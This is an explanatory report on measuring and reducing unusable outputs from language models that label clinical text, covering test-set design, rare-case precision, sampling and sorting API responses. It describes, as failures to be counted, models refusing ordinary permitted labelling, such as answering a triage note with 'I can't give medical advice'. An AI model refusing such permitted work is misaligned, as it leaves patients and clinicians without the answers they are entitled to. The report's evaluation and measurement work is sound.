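# Invalid and refused outputs from language models on clinical text: measuring and reducing failures on ambiguous and rare cases

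## What an unusable output is and why medicine tolerates few of them

Hospitals, disease registries and researchers use large language models, programs that write text in response to written instructions, to turn clinical writing into data. The model reads a referral letter, a discharge summary or a patient's message and returns a billing code, a cancer stage, a yes or no for a diagnosis, or a level of urgency. Other software then uses that answer to file, count or route the patient, sometimes before anyone has read the text. This process can fail because the response contains no answer the software can use, or because it contains a correctly formatted answer that the text does not support.

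An invented telephone note shows both:

> Man, 46. Cut left forearm on a greenhouse pane four days ago. Wound now red, warm, weeping. Redness has spread about 3 cm since yesterday. Temp 38.1. Moves all fingers, no numbness. Says it was an accident, no thoughts of self-harm. Tetanus status unknown.

The task is to give the note one of four labels: self-care, schedule-visit, urgent-clinician-review or emergency-referral. Zhou and Li (2026) used this scheme in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* to label messages patients had sent to an online consultation site. Urgent-clinician-review covers potentially serious or worsening symptoms that a clinician should review within 24 to 48 hours. Its cues include signs of infection, so it fits the infected forearm. Five runs might return the following.

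| Response | Kind |
|---|---|
| "urgent-clinician-review" | Valid label that the note supports |
| "semi-urgent" | Invalid label |
| "I can't give medical advice. Please contact a doctor." | Refusal |
| An error code from the provider's content filter, with no text | Blocked request |
| "self-care" | Valid label that the note does not support |

The *label set* is the closed list of answers that a task permits, which in this case has four labels. An *invalid label* is an answer that does not map to the label set under rules fixed in advance. For example, if a rule ignored capitals and hyphens, "Urgent clinician review" would be valid. "Semi-urgent" would still be invalid because it could mean either of the two middle labels, and a programmer who chose between them after seeing the results would be making the triage decision.

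In a *refusal* the model declines the task, while in a *blocked request* the provider's separate filter or classifier stops the request or the response. A cut forearm and the word "self-harm" might be enough to trigger such a filter. Fairly recent models still refuse some tasks. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* tested models on ethics cases rather than clinical notes and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined one of 60 cases in all three runs.

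An *unusable output* is any response that yields no permitted answer, as in the middle three rows of the table. It is also called a negative output, which is unrelated to a negative finding, the medical term for a test result that shows no disease. The last row counts as usable because "self-care" is on the list and the software accepts it, even though following it would keep a man with a spreading infection at home.

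An *abstention* is a permitted answer that the text does not settle the question or that the case should go to a person. If the note read only "cut arm four days ago, sore", abstaining would be reasonable. A model can abstain only if whoever wrote the task allows it. Zhou and Li let their annotators flag insufficient information but still required one of the four labels for every message.

The same response can therefore count as a fault in one study and as good behaviour in another. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) had five models extract eight registry items for 5,939 patients. The models gave three kinds of invalid response: a value outside the registry's dictionary, a value in the wrong format, and no value. For the three stronger models, the most common invalid response was a blank, often with an explanation that the reports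 held too little information. The two smaller models tended to guess more. Fuchs and colleagues scored every blank as an error, so leaving a field empty lowered a model's score as much as filling it in wrongly.

An *edge case* is an input that is ambiguous, rare, badly written or outside the task's intended scope. In the triage task, it could be a message with no information about how fast the redness is spreading, a flesh-destroying infection that most clinics never see, a garbled dictation, or an invoice misfiled among the notes.

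### Fixed lists and free text

Unusable outputs are mostly a problem of language models. A conventional classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. It assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list and returns the most probable label, as *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) describes. For the forearm note, the four probabilities might be 0.05, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.15, so the classifier would return the third label. It would return a label even for a blank page, because one of the four probabilities is always the highest.

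A language model builds its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary of many thousands. Unless developers constrain that process, the model can write something other than a permitted label. In Zhou and Li's test on 300 messages, the conventional classifiers produced no invalid outputs, while language models had invalid rates as high as 2.7%, or eight messages.

The rate of unusable outputs varies widely by model. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, asked 46 models whether each of 29 conditions was present in each of 380 notes, and told them to end with yes or no. Many did not, and the researchers needed another model to extract their answers. About 4% of the roughly 507,000 responses were still missing because of refusals, content filters, empty strings or unparseable text. Qwen 1 14B, an older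 model, gave no usable answer 65% of the time, while 42 of the 46 models stayed below 2.8%.

A classifier that always returns a valid label can still return the wrong one. In Zhou and Li's test, the best conventional classifier, BioBERT, never returned an invalid label but found only 7 of the 26 emergencies. Claude Haiku 4.5, with twelve worked examples in its prompt, found 17, also without an invalid label. The comparison somewhat favors the language model, because BioBERT had learned from only 700 examples, which another language model had labelled. Still, the difference explains why people use models that answer in free text, even though such models can return invalid labels.

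A test should count wrong answers as well as unusable outputs. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, gave models 4,214 heart-registry questions about 25 patients and told them to answer when confident and decline otherwise. The models declined 1% of the time and contradicted the consensus of two trained abstractors 9% of the time. Accuracy fell from 96% on questions about medications and events to 62% on questions about when something happened, for which the records may give several times. The sample of patients is small and a company that sells registry abstraction ran the study, but neither fact obviously makes the models look worse than they are.

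### Precision when the condition is rare

Two measures distinguish wrongly assigned labels from missed ones. *Precision*, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of assigned labels that are correct. *Recall*, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of cases that should get a label and do. On the registry questions where accuracy fell below 80%, Matheson and colleagues measured recall above 90% and precision below 60%, so the models found most of the true cases but also assigned labels to many cases that should not have had them.

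Precision drops sharply when a condition is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 notes describe a true case. A system with 95% sensitivity finds 95 of them and misses 5. If its specificity, the share of notes without the condition that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 99,900 notes, which gives 999 false alarms. Its precision is therefore 95 out of 1,094 flagged notes, or 8.7%.

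The same system looks very different as the condition becomes more or less common:

| True cases per 100,000 notes | Cases found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91.3% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49.0% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |

Raising sensitivity hardly improves precision. Even if the system found all 100 cases, precision in the third row would be 9.1%. Reaching 50% would require no more than 95 false alarms, or a specificity of about 99.9%.

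The positive likelihood ratio gives the same result in fewer steps. It is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95. Multiplying the odds before the test, 100 to 99,900, by 95 gives the odds after a flag, 95 to 999. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of programs that predict future events, applies this method to the ratios of 6 to 10 it found in published work. Among patients leaving hospital after self-harm, about 16% of whom harm themselves again within a year, precision would be 53% to 66%. For suicide in the general population, at 0.01% a year, precision would be 0.06% to 0.10%.

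The same arithmetic applies to language models on clinical text. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review, reports a prospective comparison in which a model searched hospital encounters for immune-related adverse events, injuries that some cancer drugs cause by making the immune system attack healthy tissue. The model's sensitivity was about 95%, its specificity about 94%, and its precision about 15%.

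Clinical notes are hard to classify partly because they may mention colitis as a risk to discuss with the patient, as unlikely, or as the result of something other than the drug. *irAE-GPT* (Bejan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older GPT models on the records of 442 patients and found relatively high sensitivity and specificity but only moderate precision. Such false positives can still be correctly formatted "Yes" answers. The paper's error analysis traced much of the difficulty to causation, since the model had to find the event and also link it to the drug.

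Developers can raise precision by accepting that an algorithm will miss more cases. In *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 42 rule-based algorithms for 34 rare diseases, using coded records rather than notes. Median specificity was 99.9966%, but median precision, adjusted to published disease rates, was still only 3.1%. Median sensitivity was 3.8%, so the typical algorithm missed nearly all the known cases. Most of these researchers work for the company that makes the tool, and they defend the trade-off on the grounds that a clinician has few charts to review and a missed patient is no worse off than before. That argument holds for a search that supplements ordinary care, but it would not hold for a system that replaces a person reading the notes.

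The harm from a precision of 8.7% also depends on how the flags are used. A nurse who checks each flag reads eleven or twelve notes for every true case, which may be worthwhile for a treatable disease. If the flags go straight into a registry, about nine in ten entries are false.

Because either measure can look good while the other collapses, researchers often combine them in *F1*, their harmonic mean:

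F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the worked example, F1 is 0.16, much closer to the poor precision than to the excellent recall. *Macro-F1* is the unweighted mean of F1 over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had F1 scores of 0.532, 0.469, 0.341 and 0.557 on Zhou and Li's four labels, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.475. A program that answered "self-care" to every message would be right on 48% of their messages, but its macro-F1 would be 0.16.

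### Answers that go missing

Someone usually sees a false alarm, but a missing answer may go unnoticed. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* that medicine worries too little about missing answers. They define a precision error as a claim in the output that the patient's data do not support, and a recall error as the omission of something important that the data do support. In a tool that answers questions about a patient's history, a precision error is an answer drawn from incorrect information, and a recall error is a non-answer or an answer from an outdated result. In a tool that suggests diagnoses, a precision error is a spurious history that supports the wrong diagnosis, and a recall error is the absence of the history that would have justified the right one.

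Their case rests on how people catch each kind of error. A tool can link every claim to the note it came from, so a reader who doubts a claim can check it, even if many never do. An omission has no link, so the only complete check is to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was meant to save. All eight clinicians whom Roberts had interviewed for a continuing study raised invented facts as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until asked. The article is a perspective, and they concede that they know of no large study of the harm.

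Roberts and colleagues are mainly concerned with the search step that picks documents from a long record for the model to read. An unusable output can leave the same gap, but software can count it. It becomes dangerous when the next program reads a blank as a "no" or skips it. A search for trial candidates with stage III cancer then misses the patient whose stage field is empty. If a filter blocked the note about the man with the infected arm, he has no place in a work queue sorted by urgency. At 4%, the rate across Mukherjee's 46 models, 4,000 of 100,000 notes would have no answer, forty times the 100 true cases in the worked example. If the failures were spread evenly, four of those cases would be among them. But the failures may well be uneven. In the heart-registry study, the models declined 0.2% of the simplest questions and 4.9% of those about timing.

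Patients have been harmed when hospital software had nowhere to put an unmatched value. The VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022) describes a records system, which did not use AI, that the US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced at a medical centre in Washington State. Clinicians could choose a destination that did not match an order, and the system then sent the order, without warning, to a queue that staff could not see. More than 11,000 orders went there between October 2020 and June 2021. Reviewers later identified 149 adverse events, two of them major. In one, a homeless patient at risk of suicide never got a follow-up psychiatric appointment, and later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand. The department's older system had alerted clinicians to invalid orders and had not let them sign those orders.

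The equivalent safeguard for a language model takes some preparation. Testers first build a test set with enough edge cases, because easy notes produce few failures. They then sort the outputs by cause, since a malformed label, a refusal and a block can all end up as the same empty cell. Only after sorting do they score the outputs, reporting both accuracy and coverage, the share of inputs that got a usable answer. Each cause needs its own fix, because a stricter output format has no effect on a provider's filter. Some cases will remain after every fix, so before the system goes live, someone has to decide who will read them and how soon.

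## Building a test set that contains the hard cases

A random sample of clinical notes consists mostly of easy ones. If edge cases make up 1% of a hospital's notes, 300 random notes contain about three, and a model that fails only on those three still scores 99%. Testers therefore select hard cases deliberately. They list the kinds of edge case, sample each kind separately, have clinicians label the notes, and specify the correct output for each one. They then weight the results by how often each kind occurs in practice.

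### Listing the kinds of edge case

An edge case is text that is ambiguous, rare, badly written or outside the task's scope. A test of unusable outputs also needs notes whose wording may trigger a refusal or a provider's filter, such as those about overdoses, sexual assault or child abuse. Testers then break each of these kinds down for their own task. In triage, for example, an ambiguous message might leave out how long the symptoms have lasted, or give the temperature as 38.1 in one line and normal in the next.

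A pilot run turns up kinds of hard cases that are difficult to anticipate. Wang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *A chart review process aided by natural language processing*, checked an algorithm that used billing codes to find intentional self-harm. Of its 98 false alarms, 28 were patients whose notes mentioned self-harm only in a routine line such as "no suicidal or homicidal behavior or thoughts". Another 18 had harmed themselves more than 90 days earlier, and 16 had taken an overdose without meaning to hurt themselves. Each of these would be a good group to include in a test set for a language model that reads the notes.

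Badly written text is the easiest hard case to create, because a program can add errors to clean text. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested a GPT model, Llama and BlueBERT (a smaller model trained on medical text) on three tasks. A program added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words, each at three levels of severity. The most severe level of deletion removed half the words. In 151 of 270 comparisons with the clean text, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. It fell by more than half in 15, and 12 of those involved the GPT model. Deletions did the most harm, probably because a misspelt word, unlike a missing one, still gives a clue to what the writer meant.

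This is weaker evidence about clinical notes than it may seem, because only one of the three tasks used medical notes, and it involved answering questions about them. In the other two, the models classified tweets by emotion and medical abstracts by disease. The errors were synthetic and included no abbreviations, reordered sentences or mixed languages, although abbreviations are common in real notes. The measures also did not distinguish unusable outputs from wrong answers.

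Some of the improvements are suspect too. For an abstract about gallbladder cancer, the reference answer was "digestive system disease", so the model's answer of "neoplasm" counted as an error. After the program garbled words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model gave the reference answer. The score rose because the text was harder to read and the reference allowed only one of two defensible answers. Joshi's results are a reason to include more cases with missing words than with mild misspellings in a test, but they don't justify leaving out badly written notes.

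### How many notes each group needs

Suppose a system gives a usable answer to every one of *n* notes. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

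| Notes in the group | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 test cases with no failures, or about 475 with one failure. Drug and vaccine trials use the same arithmetic. The plan for *Reactogenicity of an Inactivated, Split-Virion Quadrivalent Influenza Vaccine in Infants and Children* states that 300 subjects give a 95.1% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in 1 in 100 subjects.

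The 300 cases must all come from the group that the claim is about. If a condition appears in 0.2% of notes, a random sample needs 150,000 notes to include 300 with the condition. With ten groups, clinicians have to label 3,000 notes. A team that cannot label that many might settle for 60 per group and claim only that each failure rate is below 5%.

The formula also assumes that the notes are independent. Thirty notes about one patient may repeat the same copied paragraph, so they count as fewer than thirty independent notes. Running one note 300 times measures only how stable the model is on that note.

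### Finding rare notes with a flagging model

Reading 150,000 notes is impractical, so testers usually search for likely cases and sample from what they find. This method, *enriched sampling*, draws notes from a pool in which the condition is more common than in the whole archive.

*Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* (Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues, 2026) used this method on records from a National Health Service mental health trust in Oxford. The researchers chose 1,000 patients at random from 43,791, who had more than 5.2 million notes between them. Gemma3-4b, a small language model, flagged 11,655 of the chosen patients' notes as possibly describing self-harm. The researchers preferred a model to a keyword search because a keyword list finds only the phrasings someone thought to include. The annotators could not read all 11,655 notes, so the team drew 1,352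 at random, from 628 patients. Two specialists in self-harm research labelled whether each note described an actual act. If it did, they recorded whether the act happened within the past 90 days, earlier, or at a time the note didn't make clear.

Flagging notes with the small model let the annotators find roughly ten times as many notes describing self-harm for the same amount of reading. The archive held about 119 notes per patient, so the 1,000 patients would have had around 119,000 notes, of which the model flagged about one in ten. Just under a third of the labelled notes described an act of self-harm, compared with perhaps 3% expected in a random sample.

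However, enriching for self-harm yielded few of the hardest self-harm notes. Only 77 of the 1,352 notes had unknown timing. The team used 80% of the notes for development, which would leave about 15 of these for the final test. The main model, Gemma3-27b, had an F1 score of 0.39 on them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.61. That is too few notes to tell a poor system from a fairly good one. If the team had treated unknown timing as a separate group from the start, they would have kept sampling until they had enough.

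More seriously, notes that the small flagging model misses never enter the test. A nurse might write "superficial lacs L forearm, dressed", with no mention of how the cuts happened. If the small model doesn't flag that note, the test can't show whether the large model would have caught it. Suppose the small model flags 80% of the notes that describe self-harm and the large model finds 90% of those, so the test gives a recall of 90%. The large model's true recall is 90% if it does equally well on the notes that the small one missed, but 72% if it misses all of them.

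The two Gemma models may well miss the same notes, since they belong to one family. Kormilitzin and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that RoBERTa, a classifier with a different design, slightly outperformed the large Gemma model on a simplified version of the task, which would be surprising if the test strongly favored Gemma. However, RoBERTa was also tested only on flagged notes, so its score doesn't measure what the flagging step missed. The researchers suggest adding a random sample in future work, which would address the problem directly.

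### Reading some of the unflagged notes

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, set out how to use such a sample. Reviewers read the chart of every flagged patient and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they read *m* of *N* unflagged charts and find *c* missed cases, they estimate that *c* × *N*/*m* cases were missed in all. Then:

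sensitivity = true cases flagged ÷ (true cases flagged + *c* × *N*/*m*)

The researchers tried this on an algorithm that detects the return of breast cancer from coded records. They had already read every chart, so they knew the algorithm had caught 68 of 108 recurrences within three years, a sensitivity of 63%. They then simulated reading only 125 of the roughly 2,370 unflagged charts. A sample that size would contain about two missed recurrences on average, each representing 19 patients. Across 500 repeated draws, 95% of the sensitivity estimates fell between 45% and 87%.

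That range is wide, but ignoring how the charts were sampled is worse because it biases the estimates. In simulations, calculating sensitivity directly from the reviewed charts overstated it by 13 percentage points on average, since those charts included every case the algorithm had caught but only a few of those it had missed. Calculating specificity the same way understated it by 38 points.

A team that finds no missed cases in the charts it reads may still have missed some in the rest. Tang and colleagues give an exact bound for this situation. If the 125 charts in the breast cancer example had contained no missed recurrences, the formula would still allow for up to 67 among the unread charts, and sensitivity could be as low as 50%.

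A single chart can also change the result substantially. Wang and colleagues read 265 charts from a group of 14,260 patients who had a term related to self-harm in their notes but no matching billing code, so each chart represented about 54 patients. The estimated sensitivity of the billing-code algorithm fell from 93% after the study's first 120 charts to 82% after all 530. One chart, describing a suicide attempt that the codes had missed, explains most of that drop. The final confidence interval ran from 49% to 92%. Even this probably understates the uncertainty, because the researchers read no charts from the 47,308 patients with neither a code nor a related term and assumed that none of them had harmed themselves.

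### Labelling the notes

Before clinicians label a test set, someone has to check that they apply the labels the same way. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Wang and colleagues had two annotators label the same 30 charts and planned to continue in pairs until kappa passed 0.8. The two agreed on all 30, so they worked separately after that. When an annotator was unsure about a chart, a psychiatrist discussed it with them, and the team added the decision to its written guide.

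In the Oxford study, annotator agreement (kappa) on 160 notes was 0.86 for whether self-harm had happened but 0.71 for when. The lower agreement on timing may reflect ambiguous wording rather than careless annotation, since "a few weeks ago" may or may not be within 90 days. If two experts still disagree about a note after discussing it, there may be no single right answer, and the test should either accept both answers or treat abstention as the correct response.

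Annotators also need to work from the same text as the model. Kormilitzin and colleagues told their annotators to judge each note on its own, but concede that this may not have been fully possible when one patient had several notes in the set. An annotator who remembers from another note that an overdose happened in March may label the timing as recent. A model that correctly answered "unknown" would then be marked wrong.

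### Fixing the expected output

The expected output has to be settled before anyone runs the model. Otherwise testers will be tempted to excuse whatever it returns. For the triage task, a team might add "cannot be determined" to the four labels and write down expectations like these, using invented messages:

| Kind of case | Message | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "Cut arm four days ago, sore." | Cannot be determined |
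| Rare | Small cut yesterday, now unbearable pain, skin turning purple, confused | emergency-referral |
| Badly written | The infected-forearm note as a garbled dictation | urgent-clinician-review |
| Sensitive wording | The infected-forearm note, including "no thoughts of self-harm" | urgent-clinician-review |
| Outside scope | An invoice for wound dressings | Cannot be determined |

The instructions to the model also have to include the extra label. A system that always abstained would score perfectly on a set made up only of unanswerable notes, so it helps to pair each note with a version that supplies the missing fact.

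Reference answers can be wrong even in a widely used benchmark. MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of stroke, from a written case. GPT-4 extracted the facts from each case, and scripts calculated the reference answer from those facts. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited all 1,047 reference answers in MedCalc-Bench's test set.

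Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, first checked each answer and how GPT-4 and the scripts had reached it. It ran five times per item, and at least four of the runs rejected the answer for 279 items. In a separate step, Gemini recalculated every score from only the case and the question. The runs agreed closely enough to produce a new label for 887 items, and 286 of these labels conflicted with the original, which is 27% of the whole test. The true share could be higher, since the 160 items on which the runs did not agree are probably hard ones.

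The errors had several causes. GPT-4 seems to have mistaken hemoglobin for albumin in one case, and a script counted part of a coma score twice. Another question asked for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low. That question has no correct number, so a model that declined to answer would have been right but still lost the point. The new label for 66 items was "N/A" (not available). Ye and colleagues propose keeping such items in the test with "N/A" as the reference answer and telling models that they may abstain.

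Physicians then recalculated 50 of the disputed items, generally without seeing either label. They agreed with the new label on 37 and the original on 10. The team had deliberately chosen items on which the two labels differed most, so the 20% agreement with the original labels does not estimate their accuracy overall. The new labels contain errors too. They were wrong on 13 of the 50, and five runs of one model can all misread a rule in the same way. Only one physician reviewed each item. The audit is therefore better evidence that many of the original labels are wrong than that any particular new label is right.

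Grading against the original labels, some of which were wrong, made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than grading against the new ones. A hospital that relied on the original scores might have rejected a model because of errors in the test.

The physicians explained in their comments why some items had no single answer. Many cases covered weeks or months of illness, but the question did not specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Guidelines also differ on how to convert a methadone dose into an equivalent morphine dose. Test writers can avoid both problems by specifying the time point and the conversion rule in the question.

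### Weighting the results back

A test set full of hard cases gives a misleading overall failure rate unless testers weight each group by its share of real notes:

overall failure rate = sum over all groups of (share of real notes × failure rate in that group)

Suppose a system fails on 1% of ordinary notes and 20% of edge cases, and edge cases are 1% of what it receives.

| Group | Share of real notes | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
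|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes | 99% | 1% | 0.99% |
| Edge cases | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| All notes | 100% | | 1.19% |

If half the test set were edge cases, the unweighted failure rate would be 10.5%, almost nine times too high. But the weighted rate of 1.19% doesn't show that the system fails on one edge case in five, so a report needs the rate for each group as well as the weighted total.

When testers pick notes by a score instead of by type, they can weight each note by the inverse of its chance of selection. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which analyzed police crash reports rather than medical text, included extra reports from the score range where its model was least certain. A report with a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five. With this weighting, the extra reports make the estimate more precise without pushing it up or down.

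The shares are also estimates, usually made by labelling a plain random sample. If edge cases were 3% of notes instead of 1%, the overall failure rate would be 1.57%. The ordinary notes need a decent sample too, because a team that labels only hard cases can learn how its system fails but can't estimate how often it fails overall. Three failures in 300 ordinary notes are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 2.9%, and almost all of that uncertainty carries over to the overall rate. Sixty failures in 300 edge cases give a range of about 16% to 25%, which changes the overall rate by less than 0.1 percentage points if edge cases are 1% of notes.

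Precision needs the same correction. In the Oxford test set, about 30% of the notes described self-harm, and Gemma3-27b had a precision of 92%. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the rest. If self-harm appeared in 3% of all notes and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would be about 48%. The real figure is probably higher, because the notes the small model screened out are mostly easy, but nobody has measured it.

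Some collections of hard cases cannot be weighted to reflect ordinary practice. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) contains 32 real patient cases, each chosen because experienced clinicians expected something in it to mislead a model. Seven AI systems, including Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, passed 47 of 224 attempts (21%). Because the cases were picked for their difficulty, nobody can tell what share of ordinary practice they represent, and Sharma et al. warn that the failure rates "should never be read as everyday error rates". All but one case included an X-ray, scan or photograph, so the scores are also weak evidence of how well the systems read notes.

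Such a collection is still useful for finding how a system fails. The one text-only case described alarming symptoms and gave a harmless explanation for them, but six of the seven systems recommended tests for serious disease. A test set of only dangerous cases would have missed this failure, because a system that treats every patient as an emergency would pass.

Invented cases have no real-world frequency either. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested eleven models on 690 clinician-written scenarios in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*. Claude Opus 4.1, by now an older model, averaged 0.97 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario. The researchers work for a company that sells medical language software, but high averages that hide a zero are common enough that testers should read the worst responses individually.

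A test set loses its value once developers have tuned a system on it or its answers have entered a model's training data. Sharma and colleagues published only four of their 32 cases for this reason. A hospital faces the same problem on a smaller scale when it adjusts its instructions to the model after each round of testing. Kormilitzin and colleagues refined their instructions on one set of notes, checked them on another, and kept 268 notes for the final test. They also made sure no patient had notes in both the development and the final test sets, since a model tuned on one of a patient's notes may do better on that patient's other notes.

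## Sorting outputs into valid, malformed, refused and blocked

After the system has run on the test set, testers assign each response to exactly one class. They often need more than the response text to do this, because an empty response could result from a content filter, a token limit or the model generating no text. The provider's API, which software uses to send a note to the model and receive the response, usually also returns a status code, the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens used.

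### A decision procedure

Testers ask these questions in order and stop at the first "yes".

| Step | Question | Evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did a filter or classifier around the model stop the request or the response? | Error message, stop reason | Blocked request |
| 2 | Did the request fail for any other reason? | Status code, timeout | Transport error |
| 3 | Did the model run out of tokens before it completed an answer? | Stop reason, token count | Truncation |
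| 4 | Does the response give exactly one permitted answer under the parsing rules? | Text | Valid label, or abstention if the answer is "cannot be determined" |
| 5 | Does the model explicitly decline the task? | Text | Refusal |
| 6 | Does it give an answer that is not on the list? | Text | Invalid label |
| 7 | Does it discuss the case without choosing an answer? | Text | Hedge |
| 8 | Is it anything else, such as broken formatting, two labels or a blank? | Text | Malformed structure |

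Only step 4 produces usable outputs. It comes before the search for refusals because a model may add a disclaimer and still do the task. For example, "I'm not a doctor. Label: urgent-clinician-review" contains the label the software needs.

A response that the note contains too little information counts as a hedge if the task offers no way to abstain. The blanks with explanations in the cancer registry study by Fuchs and colleagues would be hedges. Counting them as refusals would lead developers to look for a safety problem when the label set may only need another option.

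### Status codes and stop reasons

A status code does not always show that a request was blocked. In Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, codes in the 400s and 500s mean that a request failed, for example because it exceeded a rate limit (429) or the server had a fault (500). But when a safety classifier stops a response, the API returns 200, the code for success, with "refusal" as the stop reason, so software that checks only for error codes will miss the block.

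Other providers report some blocks as errors. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked GPT and DeepSeek models to repeat Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 sometimes returned code 400 with a message that OpenAI had limited access for safety reasons, which the company's API documentation does not mention. DeepSeek also returned 400, with the words "Content Exists Risk", and classed the error as an invalid request even though the request was correctly formatted. A tester who counted every 400 as a technical fault would misclassify these blocks.

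The word "refusal" can also mislead because its meaning varies between systems. Anthropic's "refusal" stop reason comes from a safety classifier, so this report counts it as a blocked request. In *Chat*, OpenAI's reference for one of its APIs, the "refusal" field holds a message the model wrote, while the stop reason "content_filter" indicates a filter. Strands Agents, a software toolkit, has separate stop reasons for content filters, guardrails and classifier refusals. All three are blocked requests, but testers should keep the original stop reason because the remedies may differ.

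A block can also arrive partway through an answer. According to Anthropic's *handle streaming refusals*, which covers responses sent piece by piece, customers pay for the tokens the model produced before the refusal. The software may therefore already have part of an answer, or even a complete label, when the block arrives, so testers should check the stop reason before reading the text.

Blank responses also need to be sorted by stop reason. A blank is a blocked request if a filter stopped it, a truncation if it used up its token allowance, and a malformed output if the model stopped normally. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes stops normally without writing any text, typically after receiving the result of a tool call.

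### Truncation that looks like refusal

Truncated responses are easy to mistake for refusals, as happened in an audit outside medicine. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) had seven models rate "a human" and "an AI system" from 1 to 7 on qualities such as creativity and reliability, with each response limited to 12 tokens. Of 6,784 responses, 932 contained no usable rating. Tian first described most of these as refusals but later withdrew that description because 915 of the 932 had ended at the 12-token limit.

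One truncated output read "As a responsible and honest assistant, I would rate the emotional", which looks like the start of a rating. Another read "I cannot score individuals as it would be both unethical and impr", which is clearly a refusal even without its last words.

However, a response that ended at the token limit didn't necessarily fail because of it. All 1,024 responses from one model, Mixtral, ended at 12 tokens, and 524 of them contained a valid rating. Three months later, Tian ran the same prompts on the same models with limits of 12 and 150 tokens. The longer limit reduced the share of unusable outputs by only about a fifth, from 15.3% to 12.3%. Most of Mixtral's remaining failures were refusals or hedges. Tian's original description may therefore have been partly right, but Tian couldn't have established it from responses cut off at 12 tokens.

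The limit affected two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, far more. With 12 tokens, gpt-oss-20b returned empty text in all 1,024 responses and Nemotron-Super in 621 of 640. With 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b gave valid ratings in 917 of 1,024 responses and Nemotron-Super in all 640. Counting empty responses as refusals would have given gpt-oss-20b a 100% refusal rate at the lower limit, even though it gave valid ratings about 90% of the time at the higher one.

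Clinical labels are only a few words long, so developers may well set a tight limit on output length to save money. Testers should allow much more room than the label needs, and rerun truncated responses with a higher limit before drawing conclusions about the model.

### What to log

Tian's first manuscript gave the limit as 40 tokens, and only the token log showed that it had been 12. Even that log had gaps. Tian could not match Mixtral's entries to individual responses, and the entries for two other models were incomplete. For every attempt, testers should save:

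- the note's identifier and the run number
- the exact prompt and settings, including the token limit
- the status code, any error message, the stop reason and any details the provider gives about it
- the number of input and output tokens
- the name of the model that answered
- the provider's request identifier
- the raw text, the assigned class and the version of the parsing rules

Most of this information comes with the response. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for such APIs, has fields for a response's status, any error, the reason if it is incomplete, and the model that generated it. According to Anthropic's *HTTP errors*, every response also includes a unique request identifier, which Anthropic's support staff can use to trace a problem.

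The log should include the model's name because Anthropic suggests retrying a blocked request on another Claude model. If the software does this automatically, some test answers may come from a model that nobody meant to test. Retrying after a transport error matters less, since the model never answered, but the log should still show each attempt. The raw text may quote the patient's note, so the log needs the same protection as the medical record.

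### Finding refusals in the text

Testers can find refusals with keyword rules, with a second model acting as a judge, or by reading the responses themselves.

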